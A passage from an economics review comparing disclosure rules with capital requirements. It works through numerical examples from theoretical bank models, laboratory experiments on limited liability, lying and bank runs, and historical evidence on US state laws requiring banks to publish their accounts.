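Now suppose a disclosure rule helps the regulator weed out some bad applicants, so that 70 of every 100 licensed bankers are good. If the bad ones still stay out, the total gain rises to $126 million. But depositors now think better of the average banker, so they would accept a promise of $1.47 from a mixed group instead of $1.52. At the lower rate each banker can attract about $2.1 million, which makes running a bank worthwhile for the 30 bad bankers. The good bankers accept the mixed market because they too can borrow more at a lower rate. The good bankers make about $131 million and the bad bankers lose about $19 million,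 so the total gain is $112.5 million, less than before the rule. Either outcome is possible, depending on what depositors believe about a bank that changes its terms.

A capital requirement can determine which outcome occurs. A limit of $2 in deposits per dollar of the banker's own money is not enough, because bad bankers could still profit at the lower interest rate. In Biswas and Koufopoulos's model, the regulator also threatens to tighten the limit permanently, to about $1.78 in this example, if banks start to offer the terms of a mixed market. Bad bankers would lose out under that tighter limit, so they never enter and the regulator never has to impose it. The economy then gets the full $126 million. Biswas and Koufopoulos conclude that disclosure always improves welfare when a regulator combines it with well-designed capital regulation.

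That "always" holds only if the regulator knows how many bankers are good and how good their projects are. The best rule to combine with disclosure may also be one that makes banks borrow more, the opposite of a capital requirement. In the example, this happens once more than about 76 of every 100 bankers are good, because the gains from larger banks then exceed the losses from bad ones. "Welfare" here means the total return on investment. It leaves out the wider damage from bank failures, which the paper acknowledges could strengthen the case for high capital requirements.

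### Standards set in advance and disclosure after a shock

A regulator usually has to set standards in advance, but it can decide what to disclose after events unfold. *Rules versus Disclosure* (Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann, 2024) models this difference. The regulator first sets a minimum level of care for a bank's lending. After the economy does well or badly, the regulator inspects the bank's assets and chooses how much to reveal to potential buyers. It wants the bank to sell the assets because a bank that keeps bad ones may need a bailout, and neither the bank nor the buyers take that cost into account.

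Suppose a good asset is worth $100 to investors and $70 to the bank, and a bad one is worth $50 to investors and $55 to the bank. If investors cannot tell them apart, they pay the average value to investors. A bank will not sell a good asset for less than $70, so good assets sell only if they make up at least 40% of the total. If a downturn leaves 30 good assets and 70 bad ones, the average falls to $65 and no bank sells a good asset.

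If the regulator identifies every bad asset, the 30 good ones can be sold. If it exposes just 25 of the bad ones and passes the other 45 as good, the remaining 75 assets are worth $70 on average and can all be sold. The regulator prefers this partial disclosure if getting a bad asset off the bank's books is worth more than $5 to society.

Banks that expect such leniency have less reason to lend carefully. A regulator whose only tool is disclosure has to trade off careful lending against a working market, and Fuchs and colleagues find that full disclosure is best when bailouts would cost society little. A minimum standard eases this conflict by directly requiring banks to take care. But a regulator with only a standard has to set it high enough to guard against downturns, which also burdens banks in good times. If the regulator can also disclose more in a downturn, it can set a lower standard.

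The best policy therefore uses both tools. A stricter standard calls for less disclosure, so a regulator that cannot enforce high standards should reveal more. Fuchs and colleagues also find that the banks whose failure would harm society most should face stricter standards and less disclosure. Banks would choose full disclosure and, when the economy is volatile, lower standards than the regulator wants.

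### When depositors move to a rival

Disclosure by one bank can also change how another behaves. Lucas Mahieux models this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Climate-Related Disclosures, Market Discipline, and Banks' Risk-Taking*. A "brown" bank funds profitable projects that do a lot of environmental harm, and a "green" bank funds less profitable projects that do less. Depositors know which bank is which, and to varying degrees they dislike funding the brown one. They do not know whether the brown bank's project is exposed to climate risk, meaning that climate change could cause it to fail.

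If the brown bank has no competitor, disclosing this risk has the standard effect. Insurance covers only part of the deposits, so the interest rate then reflects the risk and the bank has more reason to choose a safe project. Fewer people deposit their money, so the bank also invests less in brown projects.

When the two banks compete, some of those depositors move to the green bank. The green bank then has more borrowed money relative to its equity, which makes a risky green project more tempting. Disclosure can therefore make one bank safer and its rival riskier, and Mahieux finds that it may raise or lower overall welfare.

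*Transparency and real effects of climate stress tests for banks* (2025) reports that supervisors' climate tests had no effect on average. Banks with strong climate-related incentives did cut back long-term lending, but some business moved to banks with weaker commitments and looser regulation. This is only a partial parallel to Mahieux's model, which concerns depositors rather than borrowers, and it does not test that model. But it shows why a study of disclosing firms alone could overstate the benefit of disclosure.

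### Substitutes or complements

The models disagree about whether disclosure and financial backing rules are substitutes or complements partly because they start from different problems.

| Model | What goes wrong | Disclosure alone | Adding a second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | Owners lend carelessly at the deposit insurer's expense | More care if borrowing is fixed, possibly less if it can rise | A binding capital requirement ensures more care |
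| Biswas and Koufopoulos | Bad bankers pass for good ones | May draw bad bankers in | Well-designed limits on borrowing make disclosure beneficial |
| Fuchs and colleagues | Good assets go unsold after a shock | Sets careful lending against a working market | Minimum standards secure care, so less disclosure is needed |
| Mahieux | A bank takes climate risk with depositors' money | A safer brown bank, possibly a riskier green one | Not modelled |

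The papers also address different questions, so their conclusions are compatible. König and colleagues, like Biswas and Koufopoulos, find that a capital rule makes disclosure more useful. Fuchs and colleagues find that a regulator should disclose less once standards are stricter.

The "rules" in the last of these models are operating standards of any kind, and Fuchs and colleagues do not present the model as a full analysis of capital requirements. They treat holding more capital partly as taking more care, which would reduce the best amount of disclosure. But they also note that a well-capitalised bank is less likely to need a bailout, and in their model a lower bailout cost increases the best amount of disclosure. The net effect of capital is therefore unclear. Other work they cite is also mixed. Décamps, Rochet and Roger (2004) found that market discipline can reduce the need for capital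 regulation, while Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023) found that raising capital first lets a regulator run more informative stress tests.

The strongest case for combining disclosure rules with capital rules is limited to firms that can respond to disclosure by borrowing more, since a limit on borrowing then protects the benefit of disclosure. This argument has little force for a firm that has no debt.

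### When the losses fall on outsiders

Of these models, only Mahieux's includes people whom a firm's projects physically harm, so what the others imply for third-party harm must be inferred. A change to the first example shows the basic difficulty. Suppose a failed gamble leaves the bank with $80 instead of $60 but also does $50 of damage to its neighbours. The gamble now returns $108 on average, against $106 from safe lending, but it does $10 of expected harm. Lenders who know all this ask for $98.75. The owners average $13 from the gamble and $11 from safe lending, so they gamble even though the lenders know.

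The result changes if the neighbours can sue and must be paid before the lenders. Of the $80 left after a failure, $50 would go to the neighbours and $30 to the lenders, who would therefore ask for $111.25. The gamble would then earn the owners only $3 on average, so they would choose safe lending. If the lenders are secured and rank ahead of the neighbours, as American bankruptcy law allows, they would again ask for $98.75. Lenders will charge for the risk of harm to outsiders only if compensating those outsiders would reduce the lenders' own repayment.

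Accident victims would be in much the same position as the deposit insurer in the model of König and colleagues. They have a claim on the firm but cannot charge it more as it borrows more. If disclosure leads the firm to take on short-term debt, lenders may withdraw the money before the victims can claim it. A capital requirement would limit the victims' loss from such withdrawals, even if it did not make an accident less likely.

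The screening in Biswas and Koufopoulos would probably fail altogether, because the model defines bad bankers as those whose projects lose investors' money. A firm with a lucrative project that endangers its neighbours would count as good, and it would want to operate no matter how little it could borrow. Keeping such a firm out would take a requirement based on the harm it could do, as in Shavell's model.

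The model by Fuchs and colleagues includes a cost that the bank and its investors both ignore, and a higher cost justifies a stricter standard. Their argument for partial disclosure is less likely to apply to AI developers. It works only if selling a bad asset makes society safer, but a dangerous plant is just as dangerous to its neighbours after a sale.

In Mahieux's model, depositors care about harm they do not bear, so funders might restrain a firm on behalf of outsiders. But the disclosure rule covers the danger climate change poses to the bank's project, not the harm the project does. A brown bank that switches to a safe brown project reassures its depositors while still damaging the environment.

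## The laboratory experiment that compared the two rules

Economists can rarely isolate the effect of a disclosure rule or a capital requirement from bank records, because regulators often impose both at once, as under Basel II, and banks differ in many other ways. In a laboratory, economists can run the same small economy repeatedly and change only the rule. They usually pay participants based on performance, so bad decisions cost participants real money.

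Bigoni and colleagues compared the two rules this way in a paper subtitled *Reputation is Not Enough*. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the Journal of the European Economic Association. Casari had outlined an earlier version with Bigoni and Camera in *Financial Intermediation and the Macroeconomy*. According to a notice in NYU's *Weekly Seminar* (2019), he was presenting work under that title by October 2019. The outline gives the reasoning behind the design, though details may have changed before publication.

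### An economy that runs on cash

According to the outline, earlier experiments either studied finance in isolation or reduced the rest of the economy to a formula. Casari, Bigoni and Camera wanted people to make the decisions in both finance and the rest of the economy. Consumers and producers trade in the "real" sector. They can also fund financial intermediaries, which supply the cash to settle their trades.

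Traders need this service because a buyer without enough cash cannot make a purchase, even one that would benefit both sides. The outline contrasts two extremes. In many economic models, traders never need cash in advance, so every profitable trade takes place. In an economy with no financial sector, traders can buy only what they can pay for immediately. Real economies usually fall between the two.

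An example with invented numbers shows how an intermediary can help and how it can do damage. Ten consumers have $40 each. In a given week, four of them each find a product that is worth $100 to them and sells for $60. None of them can afford it alone. If all ten place their money with an intermediary, it has $400 and can pay for all four purchases, and each buyer repays the extra $20 later. The four buyers gain $160 in total.

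The intermediary needs only $240 for these purchases, but it can also invest the money before the buyers need it. Suppose it puts $300 into a gamble with an 80% chance of returning $360 and a 20% chance of returning nothing. The gamble loses $12 on average, but the intermediary keeps the $60 profit if it wins, and limited liability protects it if it loses. On average, the intermediary gains $48 and the funders lose $60. A failed gamble also leaves only $100, enough for one purchase instead of four, so the other three buyers miss out on $120 of gains.

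The intermediary has no reason to consider that $120. According to the outline, financial profits come from risky investments and do not depend on the gains from trade in the real sector. Intermediaries therefore take more risk than is good for the economy as a whole, and some become insolvent.

### What happened under each rule

Insolvencies were frequent in the experiment. Bigoni and colleagues report that consumers and producers often responded by refusing to fund intermediaries, and the volume of trade fell. Risk-taking can therefore reduce trade both by making intermediaries insolvent, so that they cannot supply cash, and by frightening traders, who may then leave even a solvent intermediary without cash to supply.

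Consumers can impose market discipline by refusing to fund an intermediary, but refusing can be expensive for them. If the ten consumers in the example keep their money at home, they lose the whole $160 from trade. If they fund the gambler instead, they gain $136 from trade on average and lose $60 of their money, which leaves them $76 better off than refusing would.

Disclosure did not reduce risk-taking or insolvencies, but capital requirements kept insolvencies from disrupting trade and so increased both funding and trade. Similarly, in the early outline, a measure that made intermediaries easier to monitor performed weakly, while requiring them to pledge assets in advance as collateral performed strongly.

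The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The disclosure finding is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one, because an experiment with a limited number of participants can easily miss a small change in behaviour.

### Why reputation was not enough

Reputation should restrain an intermediary when people stop funding those known to gamble, but only if its future business is worth more than the gamble. Suppose the intermediary in the example charges a $5 fee for each purchase. It earns $20 a week if it never gambles. If it gambles, it has an 80% chance of earning $80, for an average of $64.

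Suppose also that the market has the same chance of closing after every week. If funders learn about the gambling only when a gamble fails, the intermediary can keep gambling until it loses, so avoiding the gamble is more profitable only if the intermediary expects the market to last more than 12 weeks. If a disclosure rule reveals the gamble after the first week and everyone leaves, that threshold falls to a little over 3 weeks. Disclosure should therefore make reputation much more effective at deterring gambling.

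Without the fees, this restraint disappears. An intermediary that avoids the gamble earns nothing, so it has no future profits to protect, however long the market lasts and however much the law requires it to disclose. This is close to the situation Casari, Bigoni and Camera described, in which financial profits come from risky investments. They did not discuss reputation in the outline, but their account of profits suggests why reputation would be a weak restraint. In Hellmann and colleagues' terms, a prudent intermediary has little franchise value.

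Funders also need a better alternative to funding a gambler. If every intermediary gambles, funders can see this through disclosure, but they must still either fund a gambler or give up the trade. In the experiment they often refused to fund, so the threat of refusal was real. But if they refuse everyone, careful intermediaries lose their funding too and get no reward for being careful. Theory also gives reasons to expect reputation to be unreliable. Ordoñez (2013), in *Fragility of reputation and clustering of risk-taking*, argues that how well reputation restrains one borrower depends on what other borrowers do, so it can break down without any obvious change in economic conditions.

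Disclosure may have failed because funders treated gamblers and careful intermediaries alike, or because gamblers lost funding and carried on anyway. Comparing the funding each kind of intermediary received after disclosure would distinguish these explanations. This matters for policy because a clearer report might help funders who had overlooked or misunderstood the information, but it would do little to change an intermediary that had lost funding and still preferred to gamble.

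### How capital can protect trade while gambling continues

What Bigoni and colleagues report for capital requirements is a containment effect, and intermediaries may have taken just as much risk as before.

Suppose the intermediary in the example has to set aside $140 of its own cash for its funders. If the $300 gamble fails, $240 is left, which is enough for all four purchases, so trade is safe. The funders lose $160 instead of $300. But the intermediary is no more careful, because it still gains from gambling when an 80% chance of winning $60 outweighs a 20% chance of losing $140.

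A larger requirement would also change the intermediary's behaviour, because the gamble loses it money on average once it has more than $240 of its own at stake. A capital requirement can therefore protect trade with or without reducing risk-taking, depending on its level. The finding that trade continued does not show whether risk-taking fell, so it is not evidence that capital requirements make firms more prudent than disclosure does. Risk-taking could even have increased, since better-protected funders have less reason to avoid an intermediary that gambles.

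The change from "collateral" in the outline to "capital requirements" in the paper may also matter. In the example, the $140 protects trade because the intermediary has to keep it in cash. A bank can lend or invest its capital along with everything else, so capital gives owners more to lose but does not guarantee that cash will be available when other people need it. If the intermediary could add its $140 to the gamble and the gamble failed, it would still lose that money, but only $100 would remain and three of the four purchases would fall through.

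The increase in funding is perhaps the most surprising result, because economists often worry that capital requirements will shrink the financial sector, since capital is expensive to raise. In this economy, funding was short because people were afraid to fund intermediaries, and the requirement appears to have reassured them. In the example, setting aside $140 cuts the funders' expected loss from $60 to $32 and removes the risk to trade, so they are more willing to take part even though the intermediary still gambles.

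Whether the same thing would happen outside the laboratory depends partly on where the capital comes from. If an experimenter gives intermediaries enough money to meet the requirement, they can all comply at no cost. A real firm may have to sell shares on poor terms or leave the business.

### Limits of the design

Laboratory experiments typically involve modest payments, and many use students. A participant whose intermediary becomes insolvent may earn less money but does not lose a career. In Haufler and Lülfesmann's model, managers hold extra equity because they fear losing their careers. Real managers might therefore respond more strongly than participants to disclosures that threaten their funding. But they might respond less strongly if their bonuses reward large gains or they expect a government rescue.

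Participants also have fewer ways to interpret and act on disclosures than people outside the laboratory. Large investors employ analysts, lenders write conditions into contracts, and regulators can follow up a worrying report with an order. An experiment in which funders can only give or withhold money tests a narrow version of disclosure. But disclosure also has an advantage in the laboratory, because the experimenter can ensure that each report is true and easy to understand. Many of the real policies that Fung and colleagues examined failed on those points.

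An experimenter also decides which risks are available. This makes a capital requirement easier to design, because the largest possible loss is known in advance. In the example, $140 is enough to save all four purchases after a loss of $300. If the loss reached $350, only three would survive. A regulator facing a new kind of activity may not know even roughly how large the loss could be. In practice, a firm may also discover a danger while preparing its disclosure report, and a fixed list of risks removes this benefit.

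The kind of shock can also change the result. *Liquidity Requirements and the Interbank Loan Market* (Davis, Korenok and colleagues, 2018) tested related rules that make banks keep part of their money in a form they can use quickly. When the shocks were simple, the rules reduced bankruptcies but caused a large loss of investment. With compound shocks, the rules still made investment less efficient and no longer reduced bankruptcies. A capital requirement that protects trade from one set of risks might likewise fail against another.

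Finally, the people who suffer from an insolvency in Bigoni and colleagues' economy can also fund the intermediaries. This should make disclosure more effective, because potential victims can protect themselves by withholding their money, but disclosure still failed to reduce risk-taking. Disclosure to funders seems even less likely to protect outsiders, who provide no funding they could withhold. Outsiders might still benefit from disclosure to a regulator or a court, which this comparison did not test.

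Some of the harm in such an economy reaches people who did not fund the failed firm. For example, a producer can lose a sale because a customer's intermediary has collapsed. Enough cash in the right place can prevent this loss of trade, whereas cash set aside for victims of a physical accident can only compensate them after they are injured. The containment effect in the experiment is therefore much closer to protection against a banking crisis than to protection against bodily harm.

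## Other experiments on limited liability, disclosure and reputation

Bigoni and colleagues' experiment does not show why disclosure failed to restrain the gamblers, or whether the capital requirement made anyone more careful. Simpler experiments can help because they change fewer things at a time. Some change how much of a loss the decision-maker bears, as a financial backing rule does, and others change what people know about each other or about a bank, as a disclosure rule does.

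### When a group shares the losses

In *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (2013), Füllbrunn and Neugebauer measured how much less people spend on preventing a loss when they bear only part of it. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer gave 112 students in Magdeburg €1.50 in each of ten rounds and warned them that they could lose €1 of it. A student could spend up to 50 cents on prevention, and each cent cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points. Students who bore their own losses therefore saved two cents on average for every cent they spent, so spending all 50 cents gave them the highest average payoff.

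In the "safety net" version, groups of four split every loss equally. Each cent a student spent on prevention then saved that student only half a cent, so a selfish student would spend nothing. If all four members did this, each would finish the round with 50 cents, compared with €1 if they all spent the maximum.

Students spent 88% of the maximum on prevention when they bore their own losses and 57% when the group shared them. They took more risk when losses were shared, but far less than they would have if they were purely selfish. In another version, each cent spent on prevention reduced the group's loss by two cents for certain, and students spent only 42% of the maximum. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer suggest that people felt responsible for the losses they caused. After imposing a loss on the group, a student spent about 2.5 cents more in the next round, even though the incentives had not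 changed.

This restraint weakened over time. Students spent less after other members caused losses, and the share who spent nothing rose from 10% in the first round to 30% in the last. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer compare this with Grossman's 1992 study of American savings institutions, in which newly insured institutions took less risk than uninsured ones at first but more after about five years.

Members of a mutual guarantee are supposed to watch one another, but the students in the safety net saw only the total losses and could not tell carelessness from bad luck. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer propose making members pay part of their own losses, monitoring them more closely after each loss, and excluding the worst offenders.

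### Temptation or self-deception

People may be careless with other people's money because they knowingly take advantage of its owners or because they persuade themselves that the risk is small. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), in *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, tried to distinguish these explanations with 130 participants in Berlin. They showed participants price charts for unnamed German shares and asked how likely each share was to lose money over the next two years. Participants then decided how much of €10 to invest. In some rounds they invested their own money. In others, 65 participants acted as "bankers" who invested a client's €10, took half of any gain and bore none of any loss.

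The bankers judged the risks much as other participants did, but they invested far more. For one share, the typical participant investing their own money put the chance of a loss at 60% and invested about 10% of the money. The typical banker put the chance at 53.5% and invested 40% of the client's money. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa conclude that the bankers understood the risk and took advantage of their position. Even so, a banker who cared only about money would have invested the full €10 every time.

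*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) did find self-deception, in an experiment with 286 participants at the same university. Investors could put up to €8 into an asset that either earned 75 cents on each euro or lost the whole euro. Before each decision, they saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, which was too short to count them. The investment would succeed if most of the dots were red. Investors then estimated the chance of success and chose how much to invest.

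Investors bore the whole loss in some rounds, while in the rest another participant bore 75% of it and received none of the gains. The grids in both kinds of round had the same numbers of red dots in different patterns, so each investor judged equivalent evidence twice without recognising it.

When someone else bore most of the loss, average investment rose from 29% to 43% of the money, and the average estimate of success rose from 45% to 50%. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues attribute about a third of the extra investment to this optimism and the rest to the change in incentives. Spreading the losses over many people instead of one made no detectable difference.

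To find out where the optimism came from, the researchers added a condition in which investors still bore only a quarter of the loss but nobody else paid the rest. The 54 investors who faced this condition were no more optimistic than when they bore the whole loss. When another participant had to pay the rest, they became more optimistic and invested about 4.6 percentage points more than when nobody had to. Concern for others seems to have increased risk-taking, because investors who felt uneasy about the harm reassured themselves that it was unlikely.

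This happened only when the evidence was ambiguous. When investors knew the exact odds, they invested about two percentage points less if someone else could lose money. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues had not expected investors to take more risk when they could harm others, and call for a replication. Investors entered their estimate and their investment on the same screen, so some may have chosen the investment first and adjusted the estimate to fit.

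The two Berlin experiments differ in ways that may explain their different results. Clients in the banker experiment shared the bankers' gains, so a banker could think a large investment was in the client's interest, whereas the people who paid for losses in the dot experiment could never gain. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa also had to compare different people's opinions of the same chart, which makes a shift of four or five percentage points hard to detect, although their statistical check suggests they did not miss one. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues describe the banker experiment as having found self-serving beliefs among participants who cared about others. If that description is right, the two experiments' results are closer than they first appear.

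### Why optimism matters for financial backing rules

A capital requirement can have a large effect when everyone knows the odds. In *A classroom experiment with bank equity, deposit insurance, and bailouts*, Hazlett (2016) asked students whether they wanted to start a bank with government-insured deposits. A loan had a two-thirds chance of paying $110 and otherwise paid $50, for an average of $90. In the two classes she describes, every student facing a 3% equity requirement wanted to start a bank, and no student facing a 15% requirement did. This was a teaching exercise that made the incentives clear, so it is weak evidence of how strongly real bankers would respond.

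Self-serving optimism weakens a rule that works only by giving owners more to lose. In the earlier example, a $500,000 asset requirement stopped a $4,000 project by raising the company's expected liability to $5,000. If the managers convince themselves that the chance of an accident is 0.7% instead of 1%, they expect to pay only $3,500, so they go ahead. The requirement would have to exceed about $571,000 to stop them.

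Compulsory insurance is less vulnerable to this problem because the insurer estimates the risk, so the managers' optimism does not lower the premium. This protection depends on the insurer having better evidence than the managers' assurances.

In *When Social Preferences Backfire*, Bosch-Rosa and Heinemann argue that changing financial incentives may not be enough, and that regulators should also set more precise and objective rules for estimating risk. Their data support this, because when the dots were overwhelmingly red or blue, investors' estimates were nearly the same whoever bore the loss. Incentives still accounted for about two-thirds of the extra investment, so better risk estimates would complement a financial backing rule but could not replace it.

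### Reputation and lies that nobody can disprove

A disclosure rule is of little use if firms can lie without consequence. Reputation might keep them honest, since people can stop dealing with a known liar, but only if they can recognise the lie. Tergiman and Villeval (2021) tested this in a Lyon experiment, reported in *The Way People Lie in Markets*. A "manager" looked at three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor decided whether to invest, and the computer then revealed one card at random. If it showed a star, the investment succeeded. Managers earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise, regardless of the card, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate.

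A blank card proves that a claim of three stars was false, but no single card can disprove a claim of two stars, because that claim is consistent with both a star and a blank. Tergiman and Villeval had 84 participants change partners every round. Another 78 kept the same partner for all 27 rounds, so the managers in that group had a reputation to protect.

| | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|
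| Claimed three stars after seeing none | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Claimed three stars after seeing one | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Told a lie that no card could disprove | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Managers whose only lies were deniable | 8.6% | 47.4% |

These figures cover managers who lied at least once, and the first three rows count only rounds in which the manager could have told that kind of lie. Overall, reputation reduced the share of false announcements from about 50% to 31%. It almost eliminated the most blatant lies but had no clear effect on deniable ones. Among managers who kept the same partner, deniable lies rose from 36% of opportunities in the first nine rounds to 55% in the last nine.

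Investors gave managers good reason to switch to deniable lies. When partners stayed together, investors invested only 16% of the time after catching a lie, compared with 63% after an equally bad result that did not expose a lie. Managers who stuck to deniable lies earned an average of 203 tokens, while the other liars earned 172. Investors still did better with these unreliable announcements than in another version of the experiment with no announcements.

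Estimates of rare disasters are deniable in a similar way. If a company reports an annual risk of 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Even one disaster would not prove that the company had lied. False claims about past incidents are riskier for the company, because employees or victims may know what happened. Tergiman and Villeval recommend audits, which in their game would mean checking the manager's cards instead of waiting for the result.

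### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make the person who discloses it less honest. In a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more when clients knew of their conflict, and clients did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Those advisers had no reputation to protect, unlike the advisers in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*.

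In six sessions of 12 people each, advisers estimated the values of two jars of coins from photographs. Clients could not see the jars, so they relied on these estimates to choose one. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked them and another 50 cents if the client chose Jar A. Clients rated their adviser from one to five stars, and later clients saw the average rating before picking an adviser. A one-star advantage over the rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32%. In half the sessions, clients learned about the bonus for Jar A.

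Without that disclosure, advisers showed no detectable bias towards the jar that paid the bonus. With it, they valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus, although this difference was only marginally significant in some tests. The bias was small, since the jars held about $18 on average. Disclosure did not make clients warier. It made them 12% less likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser nothing when they saw the same pair of estimates, perhaps because they wanted to help the adviser. It also did not significantly lower the ratings they gave.

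Deck and Tracy suggest that a warning gives advisers a "moral license" to act in their own interest, since clients now know to be careful. A company that has published a general warning about its products might likewise feel less obliged to make them safe. But the disclosure in this experiment revealed only the adviser's motive, not which jar was worth more. Disclosing the contents of the jars would have left much less room for bias. Deck and Tracy also point out that the bonus was small and that advisers earned most of their money by being chosen, so reputation might be a weaker restraint where the conflict of interest is larger.

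Deck and Tracy review mixed evidence from medicine. Rose and colleagues found in 2019 that disclosing doctors' financial ties to industry made patients better informed but did not change their trust or whether they kept appointments. Guo and Sriram found in 2017 that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs. Disclosure may therefore change what doctors do even if patients barely react.

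### When depositors learn how healthy a bank is

People who do react to a disclosure may cause new damage, for example by starting a bank run. Chakravarty, Choo and colleagues (2021) studied this with 304 students in Germany in *Should regulators always be transparent?*. Two depositors each had 400 points in a bank. If both waited, each received the bank's long-term return, drawn from eleven equally likely values. If either withdrew early, the bank collapsed with only 400 points left. A depositor who withdrew alone took all 400 and left the other with nothing. If both withdrew, each received 200. Waiting was therefore sensible only if the return was at least 400 and the other depositor was likely to wait too.

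The possible returns ranged from 0 to 500 at a weak bank and from 300 to 800 at a strong one. Depositors always knew which kind of bank they had, but only some learned its exact return before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions to withdraw early.

| | Return secret | Low return disclosed | Middle return disclosed | High return disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 95% | 97% (0 to 200) | 86% (250 to 350) | 38% (400 to 500) |
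| Strong bank | 30% | 77% (300 to 400) | 31% (450 to 500) | 14% (550 to 800) |

Nearly everyone withdrew early from weak banks when returns were secret, so disclosure helped mainly by revealing the occasional one with a good return. At strong banks, secrecy protected the few with poor returns from early withdrawals. If each return counts equally, disclosure cut early withdrawals from 95% to about 78% at weak banks and raised them from 30% to about 34% at strong banks. The increase at strong banks was statistically significant.

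Some runs benefit depositors. If a weak bank's return was below 200, both depositors were better off withdrawing early and taking 200 each. Runs on the strong bank always wasted money, because its lowest return was 300.

Depositors' expectations of each other also depended on whether a return was good or bad news. A return of 450 was good news about a weak bank and bad news about a strong one. Depositors who received it as good news put the chance that the other depositor would withdraw at 28% on average, while those who received it as bad news put it at 42%. The two groups' own withdrawals did not differ significantly.

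Chance determined each bank's health in this experiment, so disclosure could not make bankers more careful. The results therefore concern containment, not risk-taking. They also apply mainly to firms whose lenders can demand repayment at short notice. Shareholders who read a worrying report can sell their shares, but the sale does not take cash out of the company.

### From students to companies

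Experiments in which students earn €12 to €38 can show how people respond to an incentive or a piece of information when little else changes, but they are a much poorer guide to how large the response would be in a company. The Berlin investors cut their average investment by about a third when their share of a loss rose from a quarter to the whole. That result cannot be used to estimate how much less risk a company would take if its owners had to bear four times as much of a loss.

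Companies also make decisions in groups. A sceptical engineer or director may challenge a manager's self-serving optimism, but colleagues whose bonuses all depend on the same project may reinforce it. An industrial accident can also kill people, whereas participants could cost a stranger only a few euros. The prospect of deaths might make managers more cautious, or give them a stronger motive to believe that an accident will not happen.

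Reputation may be a weaker deterrent outside the laboratory because a liar can find new partners. Tergiman and Villeval cite Egan and colleagues (2019), who found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that other firms often hired those who had been caught. But companies can also face lawsuits and official investigations, which most of these experiments leave out.

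Participants also received far more feedback than a company with a small risk of disaster would. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's safety net game, students caused a loss in about 43% of rounds on average, and they became more careful after causing one. A company with a 1% annual risk of disaster will probably go decades without one, so its managers may never get that feedback.

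## What banking records show

Bank records cover thousands of real firms, decades of experience under each rule, and losses large enough to ruin owners, none of which a laboratory can reproduce. But governments do not choose at random which banks to regulate, and they often tighten the rules after a crisis, when failures would probably have fallen anyway. The best studies therefore compare banks that faced a new law with similar banks that did not.

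### When states made banks publish their accounts

The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from the United States before 1914, when many states began requiring banks to publish their accounts in local newspapers. *Disclosure Regulation in the Commercial Banking Industry* (Granja, 2018) estimated that these laws reduced the share of banks failing each year by about two percentage points. The calculations are in a working paper of the same title (Granja, 2013).

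The laws applied only to state banks, which had state charters. National banks had federal charters and had always had to publish accounts. Some states passed a publication law before the Civil War and others more than fifty years later. Granja could therefore test whether state banks became safer after a law took effect, relative to national banks in the same state and year. A local recession should hurt both kinds of bank, so it should not distort the comparison much.

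The table gives the average share of banks that failed each year, using records that begin in 1892.

| | State banks | National banks in the same states |
|---|---|---|
| State had no publication law | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| State had a publication law | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The failure rate of state banks was 1.2 percentage points lower where a law was in force. The rate for national banks, which the laws did not cover, was also 0.2 points lower there, so about 0.2 points of the difference for state banks probably had other causes. This leaves a reduction of about one point, but the simple comparison is too imprecise to rule out chance.

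Granja then added a comparison with state banks elsewhere in the same year, to remove the effect of anything that affected all state banks at once. This triple-differences design gave estimated reductions in the failure rate of 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which other factors the calculation included. Granja considered the largest estimates implausible, since only 1.8% of state banks failed each year without a law. In a state with very few banks, a single failure produces a very high failure rate. Excluding banking systems with 15 or fewer banks reduced the estimate to one point, and giving less weight to small systems reduced it to 0.9. Even these lower estimates imply that the laws prevented about half of all failures.

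### Doubts about the estimate

Legislators may have passed the laws in response to a wave of failures that was about to end. To check this, Granja left out states that passed their laws during the panics of 1893 and 1907 or in the year after, and the estimated benefit grew. Some states also introduced double liability, which made shareholders pay an extra sum if their bank failed, but accounting for those laws barely changed the estimate.

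Adjusting for the amount of real estate lending also made little difference. This adjustment addressed another possible explanation, that a fall in land prices might have both ruined state banks and prompted new laws. State banks could usually lend against real estate, while national banks could not.

Granja obtained the largest estimates by comparing banking systems with similar capital and cash. But the publication laws led banks to hold less capital, so this method leaves out one way the laws could have made banks less safe. Without adjusting for capital and cash, the estimate falls to about 1.3 points and is no longer statistically significant. The two calculations also cover different years, which may explain part of the gap.

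Other errors probably make the laws look less effective than they were. Illinois had a publication law before the Civil War, but according to newspaper reports nobody enforced it until 1888. Some banks may also have published accounts before they had to. In either case, what depositors learned would have changed less than the law did.

Some states may have been late to pass publication laws because large landowners opposed them, rather than because their banks were sound. Large landowners profited from lending to small farmers who had nowhere else to borrow, so they had reason to oppose laws that would help new banks compete. When Illinois and Michigan voted in 1888 on banking laws that included regular inspections, counties with more unequal land ownership gave the laws less support. However, Granja found that publication laws had larger effects in states with more unequal land ownership,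 so the average estimate may not apply everywhere.

### Safer banks with less capital

Depositors seem to have trusted banks more once the banks published accounts. The share of deposits that customers could withdraw on demand fell by about four percentage points, while the share committed for longer rose by about five. State banks also paid depositors between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points less in interest. The interest figures are weaker evidence because they cover only three dates and lose statistical significance in the stricter comparison.

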